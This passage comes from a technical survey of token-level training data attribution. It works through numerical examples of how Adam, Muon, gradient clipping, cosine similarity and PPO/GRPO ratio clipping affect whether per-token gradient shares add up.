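| Score | Token 1 | Token 2 | Sum | Sum property | Independence of shares |
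|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen-denominator share | 0.75 | 2.25 | 3 | yes | no |
| Cost of dropping the token | 0 | 2 | 2 | no | no |
| Gain from the token alone | 1 | 3 | 4 | no | yes |

Each token's frozen-denominator share depends on the other token, because a real Adam step would recompute its divisor if a token were dropped. Token 1's share would rise from 0.75 to 1 without token 2, and token 2's would rise from 2.25 to 3 without token 1. The gain from a token alone is independent of the other token by definition. Removal additivity fails whichever scores we use, because it concerns the steps themselves. Dropping only token 1 reduces the gain by 0 and dropping only token 2 reduces it by 2, which sum to 2, but dropping both reduces it by 3.

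Slightly reducing a token's weight in the loss, instead of dropping the token, would have no effect here, because small changes don't flip the signs of (4, 2). A score based on the derivative would therefore be zero for both tokens.

Frozen-denominator shares are least useful for prediction when the tokens' gradients nearly cancel. Suppose token 2's gradient were (−2.9, 2), making the total (0.1, 2). The step would still be (1, 1) and the gain 3, but the divisor for the first weight would be only 0.1, so the shares of tokens 1 and 2 would be 30 and −27. Dropping token 1 would reverse the first entry of the step and lower the gain from 3 to 1, a decrease of 2 rather than the 30 given by its share.

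Some variants of Adam remove cross terms by squaring gradients before averaging them. When a batch is spread over several machines, each machine computes the gradient of a micro-batch. Standard Adam averages these gradients and then squares the average, whereas *Batch size invariant Adam* (Wang and Aitchison, 2024) squares each one and then averages, to make training behave the same at different batch sizes. *Adaptive Optimization with Examplewise Gradients* (2021) had already squared the gradients of single examples, to better estimate the noise in the batch gradient.

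Tokens still affect each other's shares when their gradients are squared before averaging. If each token of the example were its own micro-batch, the average gradient would be (2, 1) and the average square (5, 2), with no cross term. The frozen-denominator shares would be 0.67 for token 1 and 1.64 for token 2. But dropping token 1 would also remove its 9 from the sum of squares for the first weight, which would raise token 2's share to 2.12.

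### Later steps

After the first step, v mostly reflects the past. *Adapt or Forget* (2026) writes it out as

v = (1 − β₂) Σ_k β₂^k (gradient from k steps ago)²

With β₂ at 0.999, the current squared gradient has a weight of only 0.001, but that weight takes about 690 steps to halve. With β₂ at 0.95, the weight starts at 0.05 and halves in about 14 steps. A cross term later in training therefore affects its own step much less than one at the start does, and it keeps changing the divisor for other text long afterwards.

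Momentum complicates the comparison, because it also shrinks the current gradient's part in the step. Suppose that, late in training, the stored averages are m = (4, 2) and v = (16, 4), and the example sequence arrives. With β₁ at 0.9, the step is again (1, 1) and the query gains 3. Of this, 2.7 comes from the stored momentum and belongs to earlier tokens. The current tokens have frozen-denominator shares of 0.075 and 0.225. The actual costs of dropping them depend on the settings:

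| Setting | Drop token 1 | Drop token 2 | Sum of the two | Drop both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen-denominator prediction | 0.0750 | 0.2250 | 0.3000 | 0.3000 |
| β₂ = 0.999, stored momentum (4, 2) | 0.0746 | 0.2239 | 0.2985 | 0.2986 |
| β₂ = 0.95, stored momentum (4, 2) | 0.0525 | 0.1674 | 0.2199 | 0.2299 |
| β₂ = 0.95, stored momentum (0, 0) | 0.0744 | 0.2242 | 0.2986 | 0.3000 |

At 0.999, each token's share almost perfectly predicts the effect of removing it. At 0.95 with steady momentum, the shares overstate the effect of dropping each token by a third or more, even though the effects of dropping the two tokens separately add up to within 5 percent of the effect of dropping both.

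A derivative explains the pattern. If the current gradient changes by a small amount δ, the step changes by

(1 − β₁) δ/√v − (1 − β₂) m g δ/(√v)³

The first term is what a frozen denominator predicts, and the second comes from the change in the divisor. Relative to the first term, the second has size

(1 − β₂)/(1 − β₁) × m/√v × g/√v

In the third row of the table, the first factor is 0.5 and the others are 1, so the divisor cancels half the effect of a small change. This requires gradients that keep pointing the same way, because m is much smaller than √v when they fluctuate. In a training run described below, the median of m̂/(√v̂ + ε) soon settled at around 0.01, which would make the correction negligible for a typical weight.

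Liu and Li (2026), in *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW*, derive the same two routes from the gradient to the weights. (AdamW is Adam with weight decay, which also pulls every weight towards zero.) If the gradient of one step changes by ξ, the momentum changes by (1 − β₁)ξ, which is exactly linear. The average of squares changes by

2(1 − β₂) g ξ + (1 − β₂) ξ²

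For the first weight in the example, dropping token 1 lowers g² by 15 and dropping token 2 lowers it by 7, but dropping both lowers it by 16, not 22. The difference of 6 is the cross term, which comes from ξ².

To see when such changes take effect, they compared pairs of training runs that differed in one gradient and then received the same batches. In simulated problems with 512 weights, they also disturbed the weights, the momentum and the average of squares separately, and the effects peaked about 6, 16 and 26 steps later, respectively. In language models of 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they changed a gradient by an eighth of the difference between two batches and used a linear formula to predict the effect on the loss over the next eight steps. The typical error was about 5 percent, rising to about 9 percent for a quarter of the difference. Dropping one token from a large batch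 is a far smaller change than either, so removal additivity should hold well for a few tokens at a time. But the linear formula has to include the divisor's response, which is lost if the divisor is frozen. Deng and colleagues' AdamW-influence method for retraining predictions includes this response by following a change in the gradient through both stored averages.

Weight decay depends only on the current weights, so it can't be attributed to any token. A full account of the step has to list weight decay and the stored momentum as separate terms. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) shows that weight decay adds the same amount to every candidate update's score at a given checkpoint, so it can't change their ranking.

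### LESS and directions that don't add up

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, made the most widely used adaptation of gradient scores to Adam. LESS chooses fine-tuning data for a particular skill. For each candidate example, it computes the step that Adam would take on that example alone:

Γ = m̂ / √(v̂ + ε)

Here m̂ and v̂ combine the candidate's gradient with averages saved from a warm-up run of four epochs on a random 5 percent of the data. The score is the cosine similarity between Γ and the query gradient. Models trained on the 5 percent of examples that LESS selected often did better than models trained on the full dataset.

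This is good evidence that Γ helps rank examples, but the directions don't add up to a batch's real step. Their derivation assumes a batch of one example, so each direction has its own divisor. In the first-step example, the two tokens' directions are (1, 0) and (1, 1). They sum to (2, 1) and average (1, 0.5), while the real step is (1, 1).

Each direction also contains a full copy of the stored momentum. In the late-training example with β₂ at 0.999, the tokens' directions are worth 2.78 and 2.93 to the query, or 5.70 together, but the real step is worth 3. We can remove most of the excess by subtracting from each the step Adam would have taken with a zero gradient, which is worth 2.70. This leaves 0.075 and 0.224, close to the frozen-denominator shares.

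Xia and colleagues thought that selecting individual tokens for training might work better, but they judged that token-level influence would take too much computation. Faster computation alone wouldn't let them split influence by token, because the Adam direction Γ uses the square of the whole sequence's gradient. Liu and colleagues' dattri-LLM library uses the same kind of direction for LESS, so the squaring mixes token positions that the library otherwise keeps separate.

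The adjustment may matter less for choosing data than the algebra implies. *LESS* compares versions based on Adam, signs and plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* cites this comparison and concludes that the SGD version keeps most of the practical benefit, while the Adam version describes influence more faithfully.

### Separate momentum under one divisor

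To share out the step that Adam really took, we can keep a separate momentum for each part of the gradient and divide them all by the same number. Rofin and colleagues did this in their OthelloGPT study for the direct, pre-cached and shared components. For component i,

m_i = β₁ m_i,old + (1 − β₁) g_i

contribution of i = η m_i / [(1 − β₁^k)(√v̂ + ε)]

They compute v̂ from the full gradient, as usual. The separate momenta always add up to the ordinary momentum, so the contributions add up exactly to Adam's step.

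The same method works for tokens, and it counts each token's gradient for as long as that gradient stays in the momentum. In the late-training example, if the query gradient and the divisor stay the same, token 1 contributes 0.075 on the step that uses it, 0.0675 on the next, and about 0.061 on the one after. Its total from that first step onward is 0.75, and token 2's is 2.25.

Three extra copies of the momentum are affordable, but a copy for each of 512 tokens is not. Linearity offers a cheaper route. All the tokens of one step pass through the same later divisors, so the total for token t is g_t·w, where

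w = η (1 − β₁) Σ_k β₁^k q_k/d_k

Here q_k and d_k are the query gradient and the divisor k steps later. The formula omits the bias corrections because they are close to 1 late in training. The same list of numbers, w, then applies to every token of that step.

The partition describes the movement that took place, but we can't use it to infer how OthelloGPT would have developed without one of the components. Because v̂ contains the squares of all three components and the cross terms between them, removing the pre-cached component would have changed the divisor for the other two.

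### In-Run Data Shapley for Adam

*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method for scoring examples while the model trains, which Wang and colleagues designed for plain gradient steps. A Shapley value averages the effect of adding an example over all the groups it could join. With plain dot products, an example has the same effect in every group, so its Shapley value is its dot product. Under Adam, the effect depends on the group. On the first step of the running example, token 1 adds 1 to the query when it is alone and nothing when token 2 is already there.

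Ding and colleagues avoid this variation with what they call a fixed-state assumption. They hold the stored averages fixed and credit each example with the effect of an Adam step computed from its own gradient, regardless of the other examples in the batch. This restores additivity by definition, since it removes the coupling they would otherwise have to measure.

They then make the score cheap to compute by linearising the divisor around its value before the step:

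1/(√v̂ + ε) ≈ 1/A − C g²/(2A³)

where A is the old divisor and C is the weight of the new square. Multiplying this by the momentum gives terms in g, g² and g³. They drop everything above the first power, which leaves

score = η q·(c₁ m_old/A) + η q·(c₂ g/A)

with c₁ = β₁/(1 − β₁^k) and c₂ = (1 − β₁)/(1 − β₁^k). The correction to the divisor has vanished along with the higher powers. What remains is a frozen denominator taken from just before the step, and its second term splits exactly among an example's tokens. In the late-training example it gives 0.075 and 0.225 again.

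The first term is the effect of the stored momentum, and the score of every example in a batch includes all of it. This doesn't change the ranking within a batch, but adding up the scores counts the momentum effect once per example. It could also change rankings over a whole run, because the effect differs between steps.

The low-compute version barely slows training. On a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, it processed 87.9 examples per second, compared with 92.4 for ordinary training and 25.6 for a version with a separate Adam update for each example. It used almost the same amount of memory as ordinary training, while the version with separate updates used two and a half times as much.

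*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* reports several correlations, which are easy to confuse because they come from different comparisons:

| Correlation | Quantities compared |
|---|---|
| 0.058 | Shapley values from retraining with SGD, and from retraining with Adam |
| 0.11 | SGD-based scores and true contributions under Adam, according to the abstract |
| 0.74 | SGD-based scores and measured changes in loss, according to the list of contributions |
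| 0.843 | SGD-based scores and measured changes in loss from single Adam steps |
| 0.999 | Adam-based scores and the same measured changes |
| 0.980 | Adam-based scores with and without the linear shortcut |
| 0.750 | The same comparison during the first ten steps |

The 0.058 comes from comparing two sets of values estimated by repeated retraining on random subsets, without a gradient formula. It suggests that the valuable examples differ between optimisers, but random error in the retraining estimates would also push it towards zero. The paper doesn't tie the 0.11 to a particular experiment. It may come from a plot described in the caption as a test of SGD-based scores under Adam, but in the main text as a comparison of separate SGD and Adam runs. The 0.74 appears to refer to the test of single steps, but the results section gives 0.843 for that test.

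On single steps, ignoring Adam lowers the correlation from 0.999 to about 0.84, so the estimate is substantially worse but still useful. If each reference step used one example alone, as the description suggests, the 0.999 correlation confirms the first-order formula for that example but doesn't test for coupling within a batch. The shortcut is least accurate in the first ten steps, when the stored averages contain too little history for the old divisor to approximate the new one.

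Adam-based scores also did better at tracing text to its source. Ding and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, paraphrased one of its training passages, and ranked about 1,000 passages by their influence on the paraphrase. The true source had an average rank of 6.6 with Adam-based scores and 150 with SGD-based ones. For heavier paraphrases, the ranks were 97 and 193. Data pruning gave weaker evidence. In film-review classification, accuracy was 87.2 percent after removing the lowest-scoring 20 percent of the training data and 86.8 percent after random removal, a difference of about three reviews out of 872.

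### Muon

Adam treats the weights as one long list, while Muon, which appeared in December 2024, works on whole weight matrices. *Isotropic Curvature Model for Understanding Deep Learning Optimization* (Su, 2025) reports that by February 2025 one team had used Muon to match AdamW's performance on a model with 16 billion parameters, with about 52 percent of the computation, and that by July another had used it for a model with a trillion parameters.

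Any matrix can be written as a sum of outer products σ u vᵀ. The vectors u have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and so are the vectors v. The numbers σ, called singular values, are positive. As *NorMuon* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it, Muon adds the new gradient to a momentum matrix, then replaces each σ of the result with 1 and keeps every u and v. Muon normally handles only the matrices in a model's hidden layers, while Adam handles the embeddings, the output layer and the biases, so one training step can need two different kinds of token share.

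We can apply Muon to the running example by putting its two weights on the diagonal of a 2-by-2 matrix. The token gradients have diagonals (3, 0) and (1, 2), and their sum has singular values of 4 and 2. Muon replaces both with 1, so the step has the diagonal (1, 1). All the numbers match those from Adam's first step, including the frozen-denominator shares of 0.75 and 2.25 and the drops of 0 and 2 from removing each token.

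The tokens interact because both push the top-left weight. If token 2's diagonal were (0, 2) instead, they would share no directions. Token 1 would then add 1 to the query and token 2 would add 2, whether or not the other was present, and all three senses of additivity would hold.

For this to happen in general, the tokens must have both orthogonal backward signals and orthogonal activations. The pair term for two positions, (b·b′)(a·a′), is zero if either the backward signals or the activations are orthogonal, but Muon keeps the positions separate only if both are. Suppose token 1's gradient has only a 1 in the top-left corner and token 2's has only a 1 in the top-right. Their dot product is zero, and Adam's first step would treat them independently. But they share a backward signal, so Muon combines them into one direction and moves each weight by 0.71 instead of 1. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight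 matrix can have at most 4,096 directions that are orthogonal in both ways, and a training batch can contain millions of tokens, so most tokens must overlap with others.

The same pair of tokens shows that there is more than one way to freeze Muon's scaling. If G is the full gradient matrix, the step equals both

(GGᵀ)^(−1/2) G and G (GᵀG)^(−1/2)

where the inverse applies only to directions with nonzero singular values. We can freeze the matrix on the left or the one on the right, then replace G with each token's gradient. Let the query depend only on the top-left weight, so that the step is worth 0.71. Freezing the left matrix gives token 1 all 0.71 and token 2 nothing. Freezing the right matrix gives each token 0.35, although token 2's gradient doesn't touch that weight. Both versions have the sum property, so the sum can't tell us which to prefer.

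Real implementations approximate the change to the singular values by repeating a polynomial, usually five times:

X_new = aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

Here a, b and c are fixed numbers. A single round of this polynomial already multiplies up to five token gradients together, whereas Adam's squares multiply them only in pairs, so the polynomial's interaction terms can involve many tokens at once. NorMuon adds further coupling by dividing each row of the result by a running average of that row's size.

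Muon sets the scale from the momentum matrix itself, with no slowly changing average of squares to weaken the coupling in later steps. Suppose the stored momentum contributes a diagonal of (36, 18) and the example sequence brings it to (40, 20). The step has the diagonal (1, 1), and it would be the same without token 1, without token 2 or without both. Removal additivity therefore holds, since 0 + 0 = 0, but the frozen-denominator shares of 0.075 and 0.225 don't predict the effect of removing either token, which is zero on this step.

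Noise makes the average update much closer to linear. For a single weight, Muon's step is the sign of the momentum. Suppose the momentum has a mean of 0.1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. It is positive about 54 percent of the time, so the average step is about 0.08. If the mean rises to 0.2, the average step rises to about 0.16. Two tokens that each add 0.1 to the mean therefore contribute about 0.08 each, whether or not the other is present.

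*Muon Under Gradient Noise and the Limits of Orthogonalization Near Optima* (Xie, 2026) proves the corresponding result for matrices. Near an optimum, the average gradient is small compared with the differences between batches. If this noise is Gaussian and equally strong in every entry, Muon's expected step is approximately a fixed multiple of the average gradient. The approximation error is at most proportional to the cube of the signal-to-noise ratio, so it can be large earlier in training, when the average gradient is large relative to the noise.

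An individual step is the sum of a linear part and a residual. The linear part is the average step plus a multiple of the noise, and the residual averages to zero and is uncorrelated with the noise. Xie doesn't discuss tokens, but it follows that close to the optimum, the linear part is a rescaled gradient and splits exactly across tokens, while the residual depends on the whole momentum matrix. When the average gradient is zero, the residual's variance is 57 percent of the linear part's for a single weight and about 39 percent for large square matrices.

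Over many steps, momentum reduces the residual's importance. If the noise in two momentum matrices has a correlation of 0.95, their residuals have a correlation of at most 0.95³, or 0.86. The residuals therefore cancel faster than the linear parts do. With a momentum coefficient of 0.95, the residuals add about 8 percent to the long-run variance for matrices of 64 by 64 weights. Xie proves that this excess never reaches zero, no matter how strong the momentum is.

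## What do clipping and normalisation do to the split?

Adam and Muon rescale different parts of the gradient by different amounts. Gradient clipping is simpler, because it multiplies the whole gradient by one number. If the gradient's norm |g| (its length) is at most a threshold c, the step uses g unchanged. If the norm is larger, the step uses

g × c/|g|

*On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) proposed clipping the gradient's norm to protect against sudden huge gradients, and noted that this amounts to a learning rate that depends on the norm. Clipping doesn't change the gradient's direction. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes it as almost standard in training large language models.

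In the running example, g = (4, 2) has a norm of 4.472. A threshold of √5, or 2.236, halves it, so the shares of 3 and 5 become 1.5 and 2.5. They sum to the clipped score of 4, because one factor multiplies every token. But that factor depends on all the tokens, and we have to recompute it when we drop one:

| Tokens kept | Gradient | Norm | Factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | (4, 2) | 4.472 | 0.5 | 4 |
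| Token 2 only | (1, 2) | 2.236 | 1 | 5 |
| Token 1 only | (3, 0) | 3 | 0.745 | 2.236 |

Dropping token 1 raises the score from 4 to 5, although its share is positive. Its gradient points partly along the query, but it is long and takes up step length that would add more to the score if it went to token 2. Without token 1, token 2's share doubles from 2.5 to 5, so the shares are not independent. Removal additivity also fails. Dropping only token 1 raises the score by 1, and dropping only token 2 lowers it by 1.764. These changes sum to a fall of 0.764, but dropping both tokens lowers the score by 4.

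### Small changes in weight have effects that sum to zero

Suppose that instead of dropping a token we slightly reduce its weight in the loss. With weights w_t, the gradient is g = Σ_t w_t g_t, and while clipping is active the score is η c q·g/|g|. Differentiating with respect to w_t, with all weights at 1, gives

effect of token t = s_t − F (g·g_t)/|g|²

where s_t is the token's clipped share and F is the total score. The second term is there because more weight on token t usually lengthens g, which makes the clipping factor smaller for everyone. For token 1 the effect is 1.5 − 4 × 12/20 = −0.9, and for token 2 it is 2.5 − 4 × 8/20 = 0.9. Reducing token 1's weight by 1 percent therefore raises the score by about 0.009, and the same reduction for token 2 lowers it by about 0.009.

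The shares and the corrections always cancel when summed over all tokens. The token gradients sum to g, so the fractions (g·g_t)/|g|² sum to 1 and the corrections sum to F, as the shares do. You can also see this by raising every token's weight by 1 percent. This makes g 1 percent longer, but clipping cuts it back to the same length, so the step doesn't change.

This argument applies to any update that ignores the overall scale of the gradient, including Adam's first step, where both effects were zero. For such an update, shares that match the effects of small changes in weight cannot sum to a nonzero score.

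The effects are dot products with a different query, the part of q perpendicular to g. In the example, this part is (−0.6, 1.2). Multiplying it by the factor of 0.5 and taking the dot product with (3, 0) gives −0.9 again.

Training runs normally clip the gradient of the whole batch, so g here is the batch gradient. The effects sum to zero over all the tokens in the batch, but not necessarily over those in a single sequence. A bigger batch doesn't by itself make the shares better predictions. Suppose the other sequences contribute (36, 18), for a total of (40, 20), and the threshold is the same as before. Our two tokens now have shares of 0.15 and 0.25, but dropping token 1 raises the score by 0.094, dropping token 2 lowers it by 0.096, and dropping both changes nothing. The effects of dropping each token separately nearly add up to the effect of dropping both, but these effects don't match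 the shares.

The tokens' shares are closer to the effects of a small change when the query has little to do with the batch as a whole. If the other sequences contribute (40, −20), whose dot product with the query is zero, the effects are 84 and 99 percent of the two tokens' shares. A query about one rare behaviour is probably closer to this second case, and the average loss on similar text is probably closer to the first.

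### How often is clipping active?

How often clipping happens varies so much between training runs that it's worth checking the log. A threshold of 1 is common, and *Gradient Shaping Beyond Clipping* (2025) estimates that it typically clips about the largest 20 percent of gradients. Published runs with that threshold range from almost never clipping to always clipping.

How often clipping is active varies widely between training runs. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.6-billion-parameter model whose training steps anyone can replay exactly. Its median gradient norm was 0.129, and clipping was active on 0.42 percent of all steps and 0.16 percent of those after the first 1,300. *RMNP* (2026) reports a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model, trained with AdamW, in which clipping was active at every step. In those experiments, larger models stayed clipped for longer, though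 clipping gradually stopped when the same model was trained with Muon. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) found gradient norms above the threshold on 35.1 percent of steps for a 1-billion-parameter model and 38.3 percent for a 4-billion-parameter one. A change to the architecture cut these to 11.0 and 9.9 percent.

Even when clipping is rare, the clipped steps may be the interesting ones. Donaghy and colleagues think their clipped steps came from odd batches, such as ones with few distinct tokens, and someone tracing a strange behaviour may well end up at an odd batch. Their run also skipped five steps whenever the norm exceeded 5, which two batches triggered. Every token on a skipped step has a share of zero, but if one token had pushed the norm over 5, dropping it would have restored five steps of training.

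Attribution formulas often leave out clipping. For example, the AdamW-influence formula of Deng and colleagues has no clipping factor, although their fine-tuning runs on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model clipped gradients at a norm of 1. The formula's rank correlation with measured effects on that model was between 0.28 and 0.67, depending on the learning rate. It is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from clipping. The step itself is easy to correct by subtracting the token gradient's component along the full gradient g, then multiplying the result by c/|g|, where c is the clipping threshold.

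Clipping each sequence separately gives each one its own factor, so tokens affect one another's shares only within the same sequence. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) tested this as a defence against privacy attacks, alongside ordinary batch clipping. The threshold in those experiments was the smallest norm from an ordinary run, so clipping was active nearly all the time. Clipping each token's gradient separately would restore all three kinds of additivity. With a threshold of √5, the example's tokens would have shares of 2.236 and 5, whether or not the other token was present. However, this would be a different training algorithm and would take a lot of compute.

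### Cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of two gradients is their dot product divided by both norms:

cos(q, g) = q·g / (|q| |g|)

For the example sequence it is 8/10 = 0.8. Token 1 alone has a cosine of 0.447 with the query and token 2 has a cosine of 1, and these neither sum to 0.8 nor average to it. The correct link weights each token by its norm:

cos(q, g) = Σ_t (|g_t|/|g|) cos(q, g_t)

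Here that is 0.671 × 0.447 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.3 + 0.5. These two terms are the tokens' shares of the cosine, in the same proportion as 3 and 5.

The weights sum to 1.171, so the sequence's cosine isn't a weighted average of the tokens' cosines. The weights sum to 1 when all the token gradients point the same way, and to more than 1 otherwise. A sequence can therefore match a query better than any of its tokens does. With the query (2, 1), the tokens' cosines are 0.894 and 0.8, but the sequence's is exactly 1.

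Cosine has the same problem with removal as clipping because, while clipping is active, the influence of the batch is η c |q| cos(q, g), a constant times the cosine. Dropping token 1 raises the cosine from 0.8 to 1, and dropping token 2 lowers it to 0.447. The effects of small changes in weight are −0.18 for token 1 and 0.18 for token 2.

Xia and colleagues chose the cosine for LESS because of a bias towards short examples. They average the loss over the tokens of an answer, and the norm of the averaged gradient falls as answers get longer. They offer a simple model of why. If each token's gradient is a common direction plus independent noise, averaging keeps the common part and cancels the noise. With a common part of length 1 and noise of length 10, one token has a norm of about 10 and an average over 100 tokens has a norm of about 1.4. (They doubt that the noise is really independent,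 since the words in a text are related.)

In this model the expected dot product with a query doesn't depend on length at all. Short answers win because their scores vary more, so they fill the extreme top of a ranking, and LESS keeps only the top 5 percent. Dividing by the norm removes that advantage. The effect on the selected data was large:

| Target benchmark | Average length, dot product | Average length, cosine | Score, dot product | Score, cosine | Score, random data |
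|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 11.3 | 15.1 | 47.3 | 50.2 | 46.5 |
| TydiQA (short answers, many languages) | 19.7 | 44.4 | 52.3 | 56.2 | 52.7 |
| BBH (step-by-step reasoning) | 19.0 | 101.2 | 37.4 | 41.5 | 38.9 |

Random examples had an average length of 105.4. On two of the three benchmarks, selection by dot product did slightly worse than random selection.

So the cosine is a better way to choose whole examples here. That doesn't mean it measures influence better, since a real step along a long gradient moves the weights further. There is also some doubt about what high cosines pick out. Xia and colleagues thought LESS found examples with the right kind of reasoning, beyond surface resemblance. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) separated the two by rewriting the questions of five benchmarks into seven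 answer formats, such as true/false, lettered multiple choice, and JSON (a structured data format). They could then compare datasets that shared only a task or only a format.

Datasets with different tasks but the same answer format had a cosine near 0.4, after correction for noise within each dataset. Datasets with the same questions but different answer formats had a cosine near 0, no higher than unrelated datasets. This pattern held for eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and from early pretraining onwards. Kim and colleagues then looked at the examples LESS had selected. Compared with the pool, single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the examples selected for MMLU, step-by-step answers were 2.4 times as common for BBH, and short answers were 1.9 times as common for TydiQA.

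The design is convincing, but the result is narrower than it may sound because all five benchmarks are English question-answering sets. Kim and colleagues also grant that data in the right format often does improve benchmark scores. They measured whole answers, but token shares might show where the agreement comes from, because the identity above gives the most weight to tokens with large gradients. The result would be easy to understand if those were mostly tokens that set the format, such as an opening bracket or the letter of a choice, but nobody has yet shown that they are.

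### Averaging over length

Many training losses are averages over tokens. For the two-token example, averaging halves the gradient to (2, 1) and gives shares of 1.5 and 2.5, the same as clipping did. The sum property holds. What happens when we drop a token depends on whether we still divide by 2:

| Divisor | Both tokens | Without token 1 | Without token 2 | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
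| Number of tokens left | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

A fixed divisor is only a smaller learning rate, so all three kinds of additivity survive. With a recomputed divisor, dropping token 1 raises the score by 1 and dropping token 2 lowers it by 1. In general, if s_t is the token's share before averaging and there are T tokens, dropping token t lowers the score by

(s_t − average share)/(T − 1)

These effects sum to zero over the sequence because the differences between the shares and their average sum to zero. A token with a positive share is harmful if its share is below average.

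Masking a token is the obvious way to drop its loss term, but it can easily change the divisor by accident. PyTorch's standard cross-entropy loss, for example, divides by the number of unmasked tokens. To test a token's share, one should set its weight to zero and leave the divisor unchanged. The error is smaller in long texts, but so is the average token's share. With 1,000 tokens, dropping one changes the divisor enough to shift the total by about 0.1 percent, which is about as much as the average token contributes.

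### Ratios and clipping in PPO

Reinforcement learning uses the word "clipping" for something else. PPO often takes several steps on the same rollouts, and at each step it recomputes the ratio r_t of each token's current probability to its probability at generation. Each token adds a term to the objective:

min(r_t A_t, clip(r_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t)

Here clip limits the ratio to the given range, and ε is a small number such as 0.2. The gradient of r_t is r_t g_t, so the token contributes r_t A_t g_t to the step. It contributes nothing if the ratio is above 1 + ε and the advantage is positive, or if the ratio is below 1 − ε and the advantage is negative, because the ratio has then already moved too far in the direction the advantage favours.

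*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) writes PPO's objective as an average over individual choices. At fixed weights, neither the ratio nor the clipping of one token depends on which other tokens are in the loss, so every token has a fixed share, possibly zero, and all three kinds of additivity hold. If we had dropped a token from an earlier step on the same rollouts, the weights would differ and so would the ratios. Another version of PPO replaces the clip with a penalty for moving away from the old probabilities, which also splits by token because it is a sum over positions. However, many PPO runs also clip the norm of the final gradient, which brings back the shared factor.

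Some newer methods use one ratio for a whole rollout. GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization), a variant of GRPO, is the best known, and Lin, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Policy Optimization*, do the same in their method TEPO. For a rollout of T tokens, the ratio is

(current probability of the rollout / old probability of the rollout)^(1/T)

which is the geometric mean of the token ratios. The root prevents the extreme values that the plain product can reach in long rollouts.

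One ratio means one clipping decision, which either keeps the entire rollout or removes it. Suppose the example's tokens have ratios of 1.1 and 1.3, with an advantage of 1 and ε at 0.2. The geometric mean is 1.196, just inside the range. Leaving out any division by length, the scores are:

| Rule | Token 1 | Token 2 | Total | Without token 1 | Without token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ratio for each token | 3.30 | 0 | 3.30 | 0 | 3.30 |
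| One ratio, kept fixed | 3.59 | 5.98 | 9.57 | 5.98 | 3.59 |
| One ratio, recomputed | 3.59 | 5.98 | 9.57 | 0 | 3.30 |

PPO's rule removes token 2 because its ratio is above 1.2. The shared ratio keeps it because token 1 brings the geometric mean below 1.2. If we hold the shared ratio fixed, dropping tokens subtracts exactly their shares from the score. If we recompute it from the tokens that remain, dropping token 1 leaves a ratio of 1.3, so clipping removes token 2 as well and the score falls to zero. The losses from dropping each token separately then add up to 15.83, although the full score is only 9.57. A small change in one ratio can also reduce the score to zero. If token 2's ratio were 1.32 instead of 1.3, the geometric mean would be 1.205 and both tokens would have shares of zero.

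### Length and group normalisation in GRPO

GRPO in its original form divides each rollout's sum by the rollout's length, T, then averages over the group. With equal advantages and ratios, a token in a rollout of 100 tokens counts ten times as much as one in a rollout of 1,000. The same is true of GSPO, because the root in its ratio puts a factor of 1/T into the gradient. TEPO's loss counts the shared ratio once per token, which cancels that factor, and divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead. Within a group, each token's weight then depends only on its rollout's ratio and advantage. Token shares from these methods are therefore hard to compare across rollouts unless one knows the divisor.

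The advantage itself depends on the whole group. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SmartThinker*, give the usual formula:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where r_i is now the reward of rollout i. Dropping loss terms doesn't change any rewards, so the advantages stay fixed and the split is unaffected. Removing a rollout from the group is another matter. Suppose four rollouts have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their advantages are 1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. If we drop every token of the successful rollout from the loss, the failures keep their −0.58. If we remove that rollout before computing the advantages, the other three have identical rewards and there is nothing left to learn from. Lin, Wen and colleagues discard prompts where all responses are right or all are wrong. The failed rollouts' shares would vanish along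 with the successful one's.

Normalising by group can also reverse the sign of every share in a rollout. Many methods for shortening a model's reasoning subtract a length penalty from the reward. If three short correct answers get a reward of 1 and a long correct one gets 0.7, the long one has an advantage of −1.73, and the example's shares of 3 and 5 would become −5.2 and −8.7. SmartThinker avoids this by setting the penalty separately for each group so that no correct answer has a negative advantage. The penalty then depends on the lengths and rewards of all the rollouts, so adding one more rollout to the group can change the share of every token in the others.

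## How do finite steps and later training make tokens interact?

Adam and clipping make tokens interact through the update rule. A plain gradient step changes the weights by exactly the sum of the tokens' separate updates, but tokens can still interact in two ways. First, the combined update's effect on the query may differ from the sum of the effects each update would have alone. Second, every later step starts from weights that all the earlier tokens have changed.

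### The query's curvature

Let H_f be the matrix of second derivatives of the query. A second-order Taylor expansion of one step along g = g_1 + g_2 gives

f(after) − f(before) = η q·g + (η²/2) gᵀH_f g + terms of order η³

The quadratic part multiplies out to

(η²/2) g_1ᵀH_f g_1 + (η²/2) g_2ᵀH_f g_2 + η² g_1ᵀH_f g_2

The last of these terms is an interaction term, because it is zero unless both tokens are in the step.

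In the running example, let H_f be −I, so that the query flattens out equally in every direction, and let the learning rate be 0.1:

| Part of the change | Value |
|---|---|
| Token 1, first order | 0.300 |
| Token 2, first order | 0.500 |
| Token 1, second order | −0.045 |
| Token 2, second order | −0.025 |
| The pair | −0.030 |
| Total | 0.700 |

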